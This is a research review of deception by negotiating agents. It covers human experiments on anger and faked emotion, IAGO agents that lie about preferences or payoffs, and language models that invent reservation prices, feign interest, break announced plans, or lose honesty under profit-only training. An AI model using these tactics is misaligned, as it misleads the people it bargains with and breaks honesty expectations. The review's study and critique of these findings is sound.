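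The experiment always ended after six rounds and measured concessions rather than final deals, so it can't show whether anger leads to fewer agreements. Following earlier studies, de Melo and colleagues also excluded the 24 people who reached agreement before round six. Every condition began with at least 24 people, but the exclusions left only 18 who read angry messages and 16 who saw a smiling face. If some of the excluded people had given in early to an angry agent, the average leaves out those on whom anger worked best.

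### Angry people and angry programs

The effect seems to depend on who people think is angry. De Melo, Gratch and Carnevale (2013) repeated the phone negotiation with angry and neutral faces in *The Effect of Agency on the Impact of Emotion Expressions*. They told some participants that a computer agent controlled the face and others that another participant controlled it, but everyone negotiated with the same program. After exclusions, the analysis covered 72 people.

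| What people believed they faced | Conceded to angry face | Conceded to neutral face | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer agent | 167 | 157 | 0.837 |
| Another person | 287 | 102 | 0.003 |

A significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the two groups differed. De Melo and colleagues report no direct test of whether anger affected concessions differently in the two groups, but their figures allow a rough one. Anger increased concessions by about 176 points more when people thought they were facing a person (95% confidence interval about 28 to 323), so the difference is probably real, though its size is very uncertain. Part of the difference arises because people conceded less to a neutral face when they thought a person was behind it.

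The estimate for agents that people know to be computers is also imprecise. It is 10 extra points, with an interval of about −83 to 102, which includes the 51 points from the 2011 experiment. The 2013 paper suggests another reason for the difference between the two studies. The agents in the earlier one had human names such as Ethan, so participants may not have been sure what they were facing. The 2011 paper, however, reports that participants were explicitly told their opponents were computers.

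If the 2013 result is right, an agent would gain much more from displaying anger if it also pretended to be human. It would then be lying about what it is, in addition to making a misleading display. IAGO agents that introduce themselves as artificial intelligences give up this advantage.

Even anger that people find convincing may drive them away. The participants in the phone experiment knew that they would get no points without an agreement, but Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) argue that negotiators who can exit are more likely to do so when the other side is angry. If so, anger, like the seller's false floor, could bring better terms but fewer deals. According to the 2026 paper, *Deal Me Maybe* found an extreme version of this among language models that bargained with each other. Sellers made relatively steep concessions to angry buyers, but 87% of those negotiations ended in rejection and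 fewer than 1% in a deal. People may not react as these models did.

The subject of the negotiation may also matter. *Interpersonal Effects of Emotions in Morally charged Negotiations* points out that most of the evidence about anger comes from bargaining over things like prices, which have no moral significance for the people involved.

### When people suspect an act

Anger can backfire if it seems fake. In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations* (2013), Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef studied "surface acting", which here means showing anger without feeling it. In a face-to-face negotiation, surface acting led the other side to demand more. The researchers attribute this to a loss of trust.

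The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes an experiment in which people watched one of three videos of a negotiator who made the same offer each time. He showed no emotion in one video, recalled something that had made him angry in another, and put on an angry face while feeling nothing in the third. Compared with people who saw the neutral video, people made lower demands when his anger seemed genuine and higher demands when it seemed fake.

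The more convincing anger was also strategic, since the man was angry about an old memory and not about the offer. A viewer who took it as a sign of his limits would have been just as wrong as one who believed the faked version. So people seem to have punished the faked anger because it was badly acted, not because it was deceptive.

It's unclear how this applies to a program, whose anger is in one sense always surface acting. Yet participants in the 2011 experiment rated the angry agents at about 5 out of 7 for anger and irritation, compared with under 4 for the neutral ones, so many were willing to describe the agent as angry. Someone who thinks a program can't be angry might suspect a trick and demand more, as the people who saw the faked video did. Or they might just ignore its face, which is closer to what happened in 2013, when people who knew they faced a computer conceded about the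 same amount whether it looked angry or not.

Pilot showed moderate emotions in the first two of its three negotiations with each person, to keep the relationship friendly. In the last one, it reacted angrily when people rejected its offers. Chawla and Lucas expected the anger to bring concessions, citing the 2011 experiment, although that experiment had not clearly shown that anger works better than neutrality. They didn't test the effect of the anger separately. The negative emotions that Agent Cena showed in 2017 weren't tested separately either, but people tended to like Cena less the more messages it sent.

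An agent that looks disappointed might gain concessions without provoking people as much. De Melo and colleagues cite a study in which people conceded more to a negotiator who showed disappointment or worry than to a neutral one, and less to one who showed guilt. They expected the same to hold for computer agents but didn't test this in their 2011 paper.

The opponent in the 2016 fruit-basket experiment expressed disappointment. According to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, it accepted an apparently even split by saying, "I'm not happy, but I want to be fair." The institute's article says the disappointment fooled people into worse deals. But the experiment didn't vary the opponent's emotions, so it can't show what the disappointment added to the effect of the fixed-pie lie.

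An agent could also feign disappointment instead of lying about its preferences in words. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) cites research in which people worked out an agent's hidden preferences from its emotional reactions and so reached better agreements for both sides. If an agent that hardly wants spices looked pained whenever it gave them up, such people would wrongly conclude that it valued them.

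## Repeated dealings and people's own willingness to deceive

LyingAgent won the 2017 points prize in a contest where nobody met the same agent twice. In *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League*, Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2018) predicted that short-sighted strategies like LyingAgent's and Agent Cena's could see their scores drop sharply in later rounds if people faced the same agent several times. Whether lying lowers an agent's later scores depends on what people notice and what they can do about it.

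### What has to happen for a lie to backfire

A lie hurts an agent more than it helps only if the person notices it or at least comes away dissatisfied. The person must also meet the same agent again and have some way of lowering its score.

People are unlikely to identify a well-told fixed-pie lie, since those in the first 2017 IAGO study were about as satisfied with a demanding agent that lied as with agents that settled for half. But someone who feels vaguely short-changed can hold out for more next time, even without knowing about the lie.

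The last step, retaliation, matters more than it may seem. Suppose an agent and a person play the four-item task three times. If the agent is honest and both sides bargain well, it gets 35 points each time, or 105 in all. If it uses the fixed-pie lie in the first negotiation, its total depends on what the person does next:

| What the person does after the first deal | Agent's total over three negotiations |
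|---|---|
| Goes on believing the lie | 123 |
| Sees through it and insists on 35 points each | 111 |
| Sees through it and holds out for 41 points, leaving the agent 26 | 93 |
| Refuses to make any further deal | 49 |

If the person catches the lie and only insists on fair deals from then on, the agent still ends up 6 points ahead of an honest one. It loses by lying only if the person punishes it. If everyone who caught the lie held out for 41 points, the agent would still do better by lying as long as no more than 60% of people caught the lie after the first deal. If they refused to make any more deals, the limit would be about 24%.

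However, someone who punishes the agent by walking away gets 4 points when they could have insisted on 35. In the last negotiation, they can't even hope to change how the agent behaves next time. People do sometimes accept a loss to punish unfairness, but an agent's designer can't tell from the theory how many would.

### Equalist and the league of 2018

In the 2018 Human-Agent League, each person negotiated with the same agent three times, for seven minutes each. Ten teams submitted agents, and each agent faced about 25 people. The organisers dropped the likeability prize because they expected people's dislike of an agent to hurt its results in the later rounds.

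LyingAgent wasn't among the entrants. Mell and colleagues describe the strategies of eight of the ten submitted agents, and none of the eight lied about its preferences, so the predicted backfire went untested. One of the eight, XDS, tried to account for lies by people.

The winner, Equalist, traded favours across negotiations. It offered the person a very good deal in the first, expected one for itself in the second, and bargained hard in the third. It averaged 89.72 points over the three, compared with 72.82 for Pinocchio and 76.96 across all agents. Its lead over the next-best agent, XDS, was statistically significant.

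Equalist seems to have lost very little by doing the favour. It scored 24.5 points in the first negotiation, against an average of 24.8 across agents. In the second, it scored 36.1 against an average of 26.7, which leaves about 29.1 for the third, against 25.9. So, relative to the average agent, it gave up 0.3 points in the first negotiation and got back 9.4 in the second. Mell and colleagues suggest that people understand that they owe a favour but have trouble keeping track of its size.

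An agent could exploit this by falsely describing an ordinary deal as a sacrifice. It would then be misrepresenting its preferences, much as it does when it presents giving up an item it never valued as a concession. Equalist may not have done this. Mell and colleagues mention no false claims, and a deal in which the agent gives up little can still be unusually good for the person if the two sides want different things.

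Equalist's hard bargaining in the third negotiation is also weak evidence about backlash, because no fourth negotiation followed. Any agent that knows when the series ends can save its harshest tactics for the last round, as Pilot did with its anger in 2020. The fixed-pie lie is harder to postpone, because an agent that has truthfully said it likes iron best can't easily claim to prefer spices half an hour later unless the items or their values have changed.

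Among 240 people in the league, those whose agent had outscored them by more also tended to like it less (p < 0.01). The pattern appeared only when the two sides had found a deal with high joint value (p = 0.018 for the interaction). Mell and colleagues suggest that people who never discover that there was more to share may not realise they are losing, or that people may care less about fairness when there is less to divide.

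If the first explanation is right, a liar would benefit, because the victims believe that the total is fixed. But the analysis used true joint value, which can stay high under the fixed-pie lie (67 out of a possible 70 in the four-item task). It would therefore count a deceived person as having found the extra value, even though they had no idea it existed. So the result doesn't tell us how deceived people would feel about an agent that lied to them.

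### No documented liar in the later leagues

In the 2019 league, each agent again negotiated three times with the same person. Aydoğan and colleagues warned that aggression in the first negotiation could hurt an agent so much by the last that aggression would be the wrong choice overall. They describe only the two best agents, Dona and Draft, which relied on controlling the procedure.

Mell's (2020) call for the next league, *CFP Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (Human-Agent League)*, listed lying about preferences, exchanging favours and hard bargaining among the human tactics that agents could use. The winner, Pilot, lied only about its disagreement payoff, not about its preferences.

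Pilot comes closest to a documented case of an agent lying in repeated play. It also traded favours, and when it owed one, it opened with a reasonable offer and then conceded three more items. People could see whether Pilot repaid its favours, but they had no direct way to check its disagreement payoff, so a false claim about that payoff may go undetected however many times they negotiate. Chawla and Lucas don't report Pilot's scores, so its lie can't be linked to any change from one negotiation to the next.

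*Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC2021)* (ANAC, 2021) reports eleven submissions for 2021 and names three winners, Agent Naji, FairTrader and Doctor Strange, but doesn't describe how they worked. For 2022, ANAC's overview of past competitions lists a human-agent league with repeated negotiations, but *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023) describes only two leagues, neither of which involved people. Some entrant in these years may have lied about its preferences, but nobody appears to have published the outcome.

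In a fairly simple direct test, lying and honest versions of one agent could each negotiate with the same people three times, and the experimenters could show half of the people the agent's true point values after the first deal. They could then measure how many of that half retaliate once they know about the lie, and how often the others notice it unaided.

### Letting an agent do the lying

People may also respond to harsh treatment by becoming less honest. Mell and colleagues studied this in three experiments, reported in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*. They wrote a questionnaire that asks people to rate, from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"), whether an agent may use each of 17 tactics on their behalf.

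The questionnaire's "deception" score combines misrepresentation, withholding information and the manipulative use of negative emotion. In the first experiment, people rated withholding information (5.09) almost as acceptable as tough bargaining (5.18), and much more acceptable than misrepresentation (3.69) or negative emotion (3.40). A change in the combined score could therefore come from people's views on withholding information rather than on lying.

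In that first experiment, 741 people imagined negotiating over something important, such as a house or a car. Mell and colleagues told some that they would negotiate for themselves and others that they would program an agent to do it. People who expected to use an agent endorsed deception more (4.17 against 3.86, p = 0.001), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

More experienced negotiators were also more willing to deceive, but this was clear only when they expected to negotiate themselves. Novices who were reluctant to deceive in person were more willing to have an agent do it. In *When Bots Do the Negotiating, Humans More Likely to Engage in Deceptive Techniques* (Blumenthal, 2020), Gale Lucas, one of the researchers, said that less experienced people may lack confidence in deceptive techniques or feel uncomfortable using them, but have no problem programming an agent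 to use them.

The second experiment, with 173 people, found nearly the same gap between using an agent and negotiating in person (4.00 against 3.74). With so few people, the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.18), but it is consistent with the first result.

Mell and colleagues also suspected that bad experiences make people more deceptive. In the second experiment, people who described their past negotiations as unpleasant endorsed deception no more than others did (r = −0.05), and a relationship appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how much experience people had. They therefore decided to create the bad experience themselves.

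### After ten minutes with a tough agent

In the third experiment, Mell and colleagues told participants that they had just bought software that could negotiate for them. Participants programmed it by filling in the questionnaire, then bargained on IAGO for up to ten minutes with an agent that supposedly represented another participant, and then filled in the questionnaire again. The analysis covers 190 people.

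Each person negotiated with one of four agents. Pinocchio and Grumpy made fair offers. Two new agents, the friendly Cheshire and the rude RedQueen, opened by demanding nearly everything, made a moderate concession when the person objected, and then conceded slowly. None of the four lied or refused to answer questions about its preferences.

The tough agents earned 36.56 points on average and the fair ones 32.04 (p < 0.001). People scored 24.73 against the tough agents and 29.98 against the fair ones. Rudeness made no detectable difference. Joint value was about 61 points with the tough agents and 62 with the fair ones, so toughness mostly moved points from the person to the agent.

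An agent can thus gain 4.5 points by bargaining hard but honestly, which is most of the 6 points that the fixed-pie lie could in theory gain in the four-item task.

The tough agents' advantage may be somewhat misleading, however. Of the 190 people, 110 had faced a tough agent and 80 a fair one, although the software assigned agents at random with equal chances. Mell and colleagues had excluded 45 people who failed an attention check or ran out of time. If the original groups were equal, roughly 37 of those 45 had faced a fair agent. Fair agents waited for the person to make or request an offer, so people facing them may have run out of time more often, and excluding those people would distort the comparison of scores.

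The experiment's main result concerns how people's answers changed. Mell, Lucas and Gratch first reported it in *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), where they also give separate figures for each type of tactic:

| Endorsement of | Tough agents, before and after | Fair agents, before and after | p for difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deceptive tactics | 4.10 to 4.32 | 4.30 to 3.99 | 0.02 |
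| Misrepresentation | 3.63 to 4.09 | 3.96 to 3.84 | 0.03 |
| Negative emotion | 3.59 to 3.99 | 3.93 to 3.50 | 0.006 |

In the 2018 paper, people's overall willingness to deceive rose after they met a tough agent, but not significantly (p = 0.16), and fell significantly after they met a fair one (p = 0.03). The claim in the paper's subtitle, *How Agent Strategy Increases Human Willingness to Deceive*, therefore depends on the interaction, meaning the difference between the two changes. No group answered the questionnaire twice without meeting an agent in between, so it's hard to say whether toughness made people more deceptive or fairness made them less so.

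The evidence is stronger for misrepresentation alone. Endorsement of withholding fell from 5.19 to 4.91 regardless of which agent people had met, which lowered the combined score. Endorsement of misrepresentation rose by 0.46 points after a tough agent. The paper does not test this increase separately, but judging from its other figures, it would probably be significant, with a p-value of around 0.02.

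Part of the effect may be due to chance differences between the groups. Before negotiating, the people who would meet tough agents endorsed deception 0.20 points less than the others did on a seven-point scale. Afterwards they endorsed it 0.33 points more than the others, a difference that wouldn't be significant on its own. Adjusting for the different starting points would put the effect of toughness between 0.33 and 0.53 points, which is modest.

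People can't have been copying lies, since the agents told none. The result remained after Mell and colleagues controlled for the agent's score, which counts against simple revenge for losing. They think people were responding to tough bargaining with tough tactics of their own, without distinguishing an honest tough demand from a lie.

If so, how fair an agent seems matters more to people than how honest it is. An agent that lied but seemed fair might leave people as willing to be honest as Pinocchio did, while a truthful agent that demanded a lot would make them more willing to lie. In repeated play, a lying agent that pushed too hard could lead people to give false answers about their own preferences, which can ruin the fixed-pie lie even if they never detect it.

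This is speculation, though, because the experiment only measured what people said they would authorise an agent to do to someone else, not whether they lied themselves or how they would have treated the same agent if they met it again.

### Fairer through an agent, or less honest?

In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (2018), Celso de Melo and colleagues found that people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. Mell and colleagues found, however, that people were more willing to deceive through an agent. They suspect the difference comes from the form of the instructions. De Melo's participants had to specify how the agent would respond to every possible offer, while Mell's only had to approve general tactics in a questionnaire, which may be easier to rationalise.

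*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., 2025) supports this explanation. In its experiments, people could earn more if a machine misreported a die roll. They asked for more cheating when they could set a general goal or choose the machine's training data than when they had to write explicit rules. Vague instructions apparently let people profit from a lie without explicitly requesting it.

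That can't fully account for the questionnaire results, because some items were quite explicit, including one about authorising an agent that "intentionally misrepresents" the person's goals and interests. The studies also measured different things, so De Melo's participants may have been fairer without being any more honest. Someone can want a fair division and still be willing to let an agent lie to get it, especially if they expect the other side to lie too.

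### Lying to a supposed person or a supposed AI

Jahan and Mell (2025), in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, compared how people negotiate when they think their opponent is a person and when they think it is an AI. All participants faced scripted behaviour on IAGO. What they were told about their opponent made no significant difference to whether they lied (p = 0.597) or how well they scored (p = 0.129), so the study doesn't show that people feel freer to lie when they think no person is being deceived. Those who thought they faced a person did feel somewhat more engaged.

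The study was too small to show that identity doesn't matter. It covered 82 people after exclusions. The published statistics fit 12 liars out of 45 in one group and 8 out of 37 in the other, but they don't identify which group was which. Those counts give a gap of 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points in one direction to 24 in the other.

Jahan and Mell also let people choose whether to share their facial expressions through a webcam. Of those who declined, 39.3% lied, compared with 16.7% of those who agreed (p = 0.024). People who declined also scored about 4.6 points higher, and lying was associated with higher scores even after the researchers controlled for webcam choice. Jahan and Mell conclude that being unseen made deception easier, but people who already planned to lie may have declined the webcam for that reason.

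Altogether, about a quarter of the participants lied. People had rarely lied in the 2017 league, which LyingAgent won. An agent that copied a false ranking from one person in four would probably gain less from the fixed-pie lie, even if it never met any of those people again.

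## Agents that misrepresent without being programmed to

LyingAgent claimed to share people's priorities because its designer programmed it to. An agent can also start misleading people when its designers only reward it for points, or ask it to get a good deal, without specifying its tactics. An early case dates from 2017.

### Learning to bargain from human dialogues

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks at Facebook's AI laboratory to bargain in free text. In their multi-issue bargaining task, two sides divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls). The full set is worth 10 points to each side. An item can be worth nothing to one side, but never to both. If the two sides don't agree, both get zero.

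The researchers first collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Mechanical Turk. They then trained a network to predict what each person would write next, given that person's values and the conversation so far. The network wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

They then tried two ways of making it pursue points. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the network bargained with a fixed copy of the imitator. After each conversation, training made the network's words more likely if it had scored above its running average and less likely if below. The second was look-ahead, in which the program drafted ten candidates for each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each candidate, and sent the candidate with the best average result.

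Neither method directly rewards lying. But Lewis and colleagues point out that people were mostly honest in the dialogues, so an agent that imitates them is unlikely to produce a deceptive message, whereas one that looks ahead will choose such a message if it leads to more points.

### The worthless books

In the paper's example dialogue, the model valued the two hats at 5 points each and the four books and the ball at nothing. The person valued each book at 1 point, each hat at 2 and the ball at 2. The model first offered the ball in return for everything else, including the books it didn't value. The person refused and also misrepresented their preferences, saying the ball was worth nothing to them. The model then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed, which gave the model 10 points and the person 6.

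This resembles the fixed-pie lie because the model asked for books it didn't value and then gave them up as if making a concession. But it never said it liked books, and it didn't copy the person's ranking. Its one statement about its preferences, that it needed the hats, was true, so if it misled the person, it did so through what it asked for.

It's also unclear what the model gained. An honest agent could have opened by asking for just the hats, which is the same deal and has the highest joint value of any division. The person's alternative was to hold out for one hat, which would have made the score 5 to 8. Giving up the books may have made the person less likely to hold out, but a single dialogue isn't enough evidence to tell.

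Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of such feigned interest but give no count. They conclude that their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". Evidence for this would include how often each version of the model, including the plain imitator, asked for worthless items, since any negotiator who opens by demanding nearly everything will ask for some items it doesn't want. It would also include whether people accepted more often after the model gave those items up.

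### Harder bargaining, fewer deals

The researchers tested all the versions on people who believed that they were bargaining with another person. In these averages, a failed negotiation counts as zero:

| Version of the model | Model's points | Person's points | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
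| With look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods was the only one to outscore its human partners, yet it earned no more than the imitator. It averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, but more than 40% of its negotiations ended without one. It had done far better against the imitator, scoring 8.3 points to 4.2 and reaching a deal 94% of the time. The imitator gave in to stubborn partners, while people often chose to score zero instead. Lewis and colleagues blame the failures on aggressive tactics, such as rephrasing the same demand every turn. They don't estimate how much feigned interest helped or hurt.

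### Cicero's promises

Meta, formerly Facebook, returned to bargaining in 2022 with Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, the same board game as the much older agent Diplomat. Players negotiate privately, then all move at once. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. One part of the program planned moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

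The survey *AI Deception* disputes that description. In its main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support there, and told Germany once England believed the promise. Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England, so a later change of plan can't explain this case. Cicero did sometimes break promises because its plans had changed since it made them, which isn't lying.

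Cicero's promises, like the agreements that Diplomat broke, were about future moves. Cicero is therefore better evidence that a program designed to be honest can betray people than evidence that it will misstate what it values.

### Told to deceive, told to win, told neither

Language models can take instructions in words, so experimenters can vary the instructions and see how much misrepresentation results. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, using Lewis's item-division task and three others. They told some agents to deceive and others to maximise their points, and gave a third group neither instruction.

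They scored the effect on the listener instead of counting false statements. A language model estimated what the listener believed about the speaker's situation before and after the conversation. The score, called belief misalignment, is

(error in the final belief − error in the first belief) / number of messages the speaker sent,

rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On a sample of 60 dialogues, it matched human ratings of deceptiveness better than four other measures did, including a count of deceptive statements (a correlation of 0.79 against 0.67).

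When told neither to deceive nor to maximise points, the eight models had an average deception score of 0.30 on the item-division task, ranging from 0.11 for a Mistral model to 0.48 for GPT-4o mini. The score rose when they were told to deceive and fell markedly when they were told to maximise points, although the instruction to maximise points could raise deception in tasks with vaguer goals. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the item-division task's clear goal suppressed deceptive framing. They also found that most of the models did poorly at it and gave literal answers.

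These scores are hard to interpret. Before rescaling, zero means that the listener ended up no better or worse informed. If the rescaling is linear, zero becomes 0.5. All eight default scores are below that, which would mean that the listeners were informed more than they were misled. The paper also reports that the instruction to deceive raised some scores by more than 0.6, including GPT-4o mini's. Those increases can't be on the same scale, because GPT-4o mini starts at 0.48 and can rise by at most 0.52. The paper lists this task among those where instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) often increases deception, but in its own figures the score falls from 0.33 to 0.16 for the smaller Llama model and doesn't change for the larger one. The order of the three conditions is more useful than the sizes of the gaps between them, and all eight models are now old.

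Other experiments tested whether instructed deception improves a model's results. In 2024, Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a platform called NegotiationArena to have a language model act desperate while bargaining with GPT-4, and the desperate model's payoffs rose by about 20%. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) allowed language-model buyers to deceive. Their scores generally improved, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose by 10.6 percentage points. A buyer that stood by a false price limit would lose deals, so these buyers probably deceived in other ways or dropped their bluffs before the deal was lost.

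### Counting lies when nobody asked for them

In the basic version of the *PieArena* tests, models received a role, private facts and the conversation so far, with no added advice on strategy. Thirteen models bargained with one another over a job offer, a technology licence and the price of a job. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and counted each side's false claims. The table gives lies per message for six of the models:

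| Model | Several issues | Price only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Grok 4 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 0.06 | 0.47 |

A message with two false claims counts twice, so 0.50 doesn't mean that half the messages contained a lie. Most models lied more when only the price was at stake. *PieArena* suggests that this is because price bargaining leaves little to talk about except costs, urgency and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro lied less when only the price was at stake.

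Under its instructions, the judge counts a false disagreement payoff, a false budget, an invented rule or an invented boss as a lie, but not opinions, preferences or vague phrases unless the speaker asserts a specific false rule or number. A model could claim that salary was its top priority when the start date was, and the judge should not count that as a lie. The fixed-pie lie consists of such claims, so these counts can't show how often language models use it.

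The lie counts are also imprecise. Two people who counted lies in 96 of the transcripts agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.64), and GPT-5's counts had a correlation of 0.76 with the average of the two people's counts.

Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to get slightly more. In the multi-issue deals, one extra lie per message relative to the opponent was associated with 3.2 percentage points more of the gains from the deal. A more typical gap (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.9 points more. But nobody assigned models to lie or tell the truth, and the analysis covers only completed deals that benefited both sides, so it leaves out any negotiation that a lie ruined.

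*PieArena* also tested a version in which the model privately tracked the negotiation and planned each message. The planning instructions recommended making ambitious opening offers and giving reasons selectively, but not lying. With this planning, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 0.33 to 0.46 lies per message, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models invented outside options, most prominently a version of o4-mini. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), buyers knew whether demand for a product was high or low, but the supplier didn't. High-demand buyers, who may gain by hiding this, pretended demand was low at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation. They did it least under the conditions in which theory predicts they should do it most, so they don't seem to have worked out when it would benefit them.

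### False floors that don't raise the price

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) provide the most direct measurements of how honest agents are about their reservation values. They used Chatterjee and Samuelson's model of simultaneous price offers, but let the agents send messages and gave them up to six rounds to agree. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some negotiations, one side was given both reservation prices, while the other was given only its own and a range for its opponent's.

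GPT-5.2 rated how honest the informed side was about its limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness. A rating of 1 meant that its statements were misleading but technically true, and 2 meant that it withheld information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when only one side was informed, so misleading statements were apparently more typical than outright lies. A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave the lowest rating more often, so the boundary between misleading statements and lies is uncertain. Agents also told some clear lies, as when a Claude Opus 4.7 seller stated a floor about $1 above its real one.

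This didn't win the informed side a better price. The buyer got between 58% and 70% of the available gain when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller got between 62% and 68% when only the buyer knew them. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices, which were beyond what the other side could accept in about two-thirds of cases, and the informed agents conceded. The informed agents seem to have treated knowing that a deal was possible as a reason to settle.

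Miceli-Barone and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 without messages, so that the agents saw only each other's prices. This removed about half of the uninformed buyer's advantage, but made no significant difference when the seller was uninformed. An informed GPT-5.2 seller therefore did better without messages. This doesn't isolate the effect of misleading the buyer, because the seller's messages contained more than false claims and the experiment has no honest baseline.

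A seller that misstates its lowest acceptable price can also lose the deal altogether. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a conversation between a Claude Sonnet 5 seller, whose cost was 22.4, and a GPT-5.1 buyer that valued the item at 26.6. The seller implied that 25 was below its cost, and the buyer repeated this when explaining its own reasoning. The seller then turned down a price of 26, which would have earned it 3.6, and neither side got anything.

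To gain from the fixed-pie lie, an agent has to learn what the other side wants and build an offer around it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models can do the first but are unreliable at the second. When the researchers told agents about their partner's preferences, the agents represented them accurately early in their reasoning. Yet they often conceded what the partner valued without getting anything valuable in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final deals. Such an agent could easily claim to share someone's priorities but fail to gain from the claim.

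### Training on profit alone

Training could change this. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for its share of the gain from trade and giving it zero if there was no deal. As with Lewis's agents, the reward had no term for deception.

Training the model as a seller raised prices by 35% or 47% of the available gain, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 on the five-level scale. With the second method, the untrained buyer paid more on average than the item was worth to it. Training the model as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the gain and its honesty rating by 0.35.

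The trained buyer's effect on the price almost disappeared in the test without messages, so its advantage depended on what it wrote. This is stronger evidence than Lewis and colleagues had that training for points can teach a model to get a better deal through its messages, but it doesn't show that false statements caused the advantage.

The trained seller relied more on its prices. Without messages, it still got higher prices, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. In a third experiment, the researchers trained one model to play both roles. In one conversation from that experiment, the model's messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before, and only its prices had become more extreme. The judge may have marked some agents down for greedy prices rather than for anything they said. These results also come from a single small model, and larger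 models may respond differently to the same reward.

### What the private plan says

A transcript alone often can't show whether an agent planned to mislead, so Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked models to write down their plans first. Groups of five agents played six standard games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote what it intended to do and what it would announce, then made its announcement, then acted.

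How often agents broke their word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke its word 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma, where people who split a restaurant bill are tempted to order expensive meals, but 15.3% of the time in a game that rewards matching the group's effort. Rates ranged from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already planned over 90% of the breaches privately. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice for everyone. In that game, it mostly changed course after making its announcement.

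A planned mismatch isn't always an attempt to exploit anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive meal and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Asking an agent to list its intended action and its announcement separately may also encourage mismatches, because it hints that the two might differ. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

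Like Cicero's promises, these announcements were about actions, not preferences, but the same method would work for bargaining. An experimenter could ask an agent to write down its true priorities and what it planned to claim about them, then compare both with what it said.

### Honesty rules and whether models follow them

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, says that in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party without representing that party's interests. It also tells Claude not to create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, though Claude may decline to share information. An agent that followed these rules could withhold its reservation price, but it couldn't invent one, palter, or use the fixed-pie lie.

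The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that by default the assistant should not mislead the user by lying or deliberately withholding important information. Whether this rule protects the person the model negotiates with depends on whether that person is the user. If a shop uses the model to sell to customers through a chat window, the customer is the user, so the rule protects them. If a buyer sends the model to haggle on their behalf, the buyer is the user, and the rule's wording doesn't cover the seller.

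None of the bargaining experiments above were designed to test these rules. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average honesty rating of 1.11, the lowest of the five models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested. That is close to "misleading but technically true", which fits poorly with Anthropic's rule. The role-play may be a defence, since the constitution applies its honesty standard to sincere assertions and exempts role-play that a user has set up, and the experimenters had written both the buyer's part and the seller's. But a model that behaves this way in a simulated market could do the same in a real one, particularly if it can't tell them apart.

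*Trilemma* (2026) tested whether telling agents to "never lie on Alice's behalf" would reduce false claims. The agents represented people in a discussion about who would take which task, and had to balance honesty against getting the preferred task and keeping a confidence. About as many agents made false claims with the instruction as without it (30 of 100 in one condition and 28 of 100 in the other). With groups of that size, the test could have missed a reduction of about ten percentage points, but not a large one.

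Some of the agents recognised that their planned statements were misleading, then dismissed the concern. One reasoned that calling its client "strong" for a task would contradict the evidence, but later decided that this was "not a lie". Most of the agents that stayed honest avoided factual statements and declined to explain their client's preference, even when the others pressed them.

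## Language-model negotiators against people

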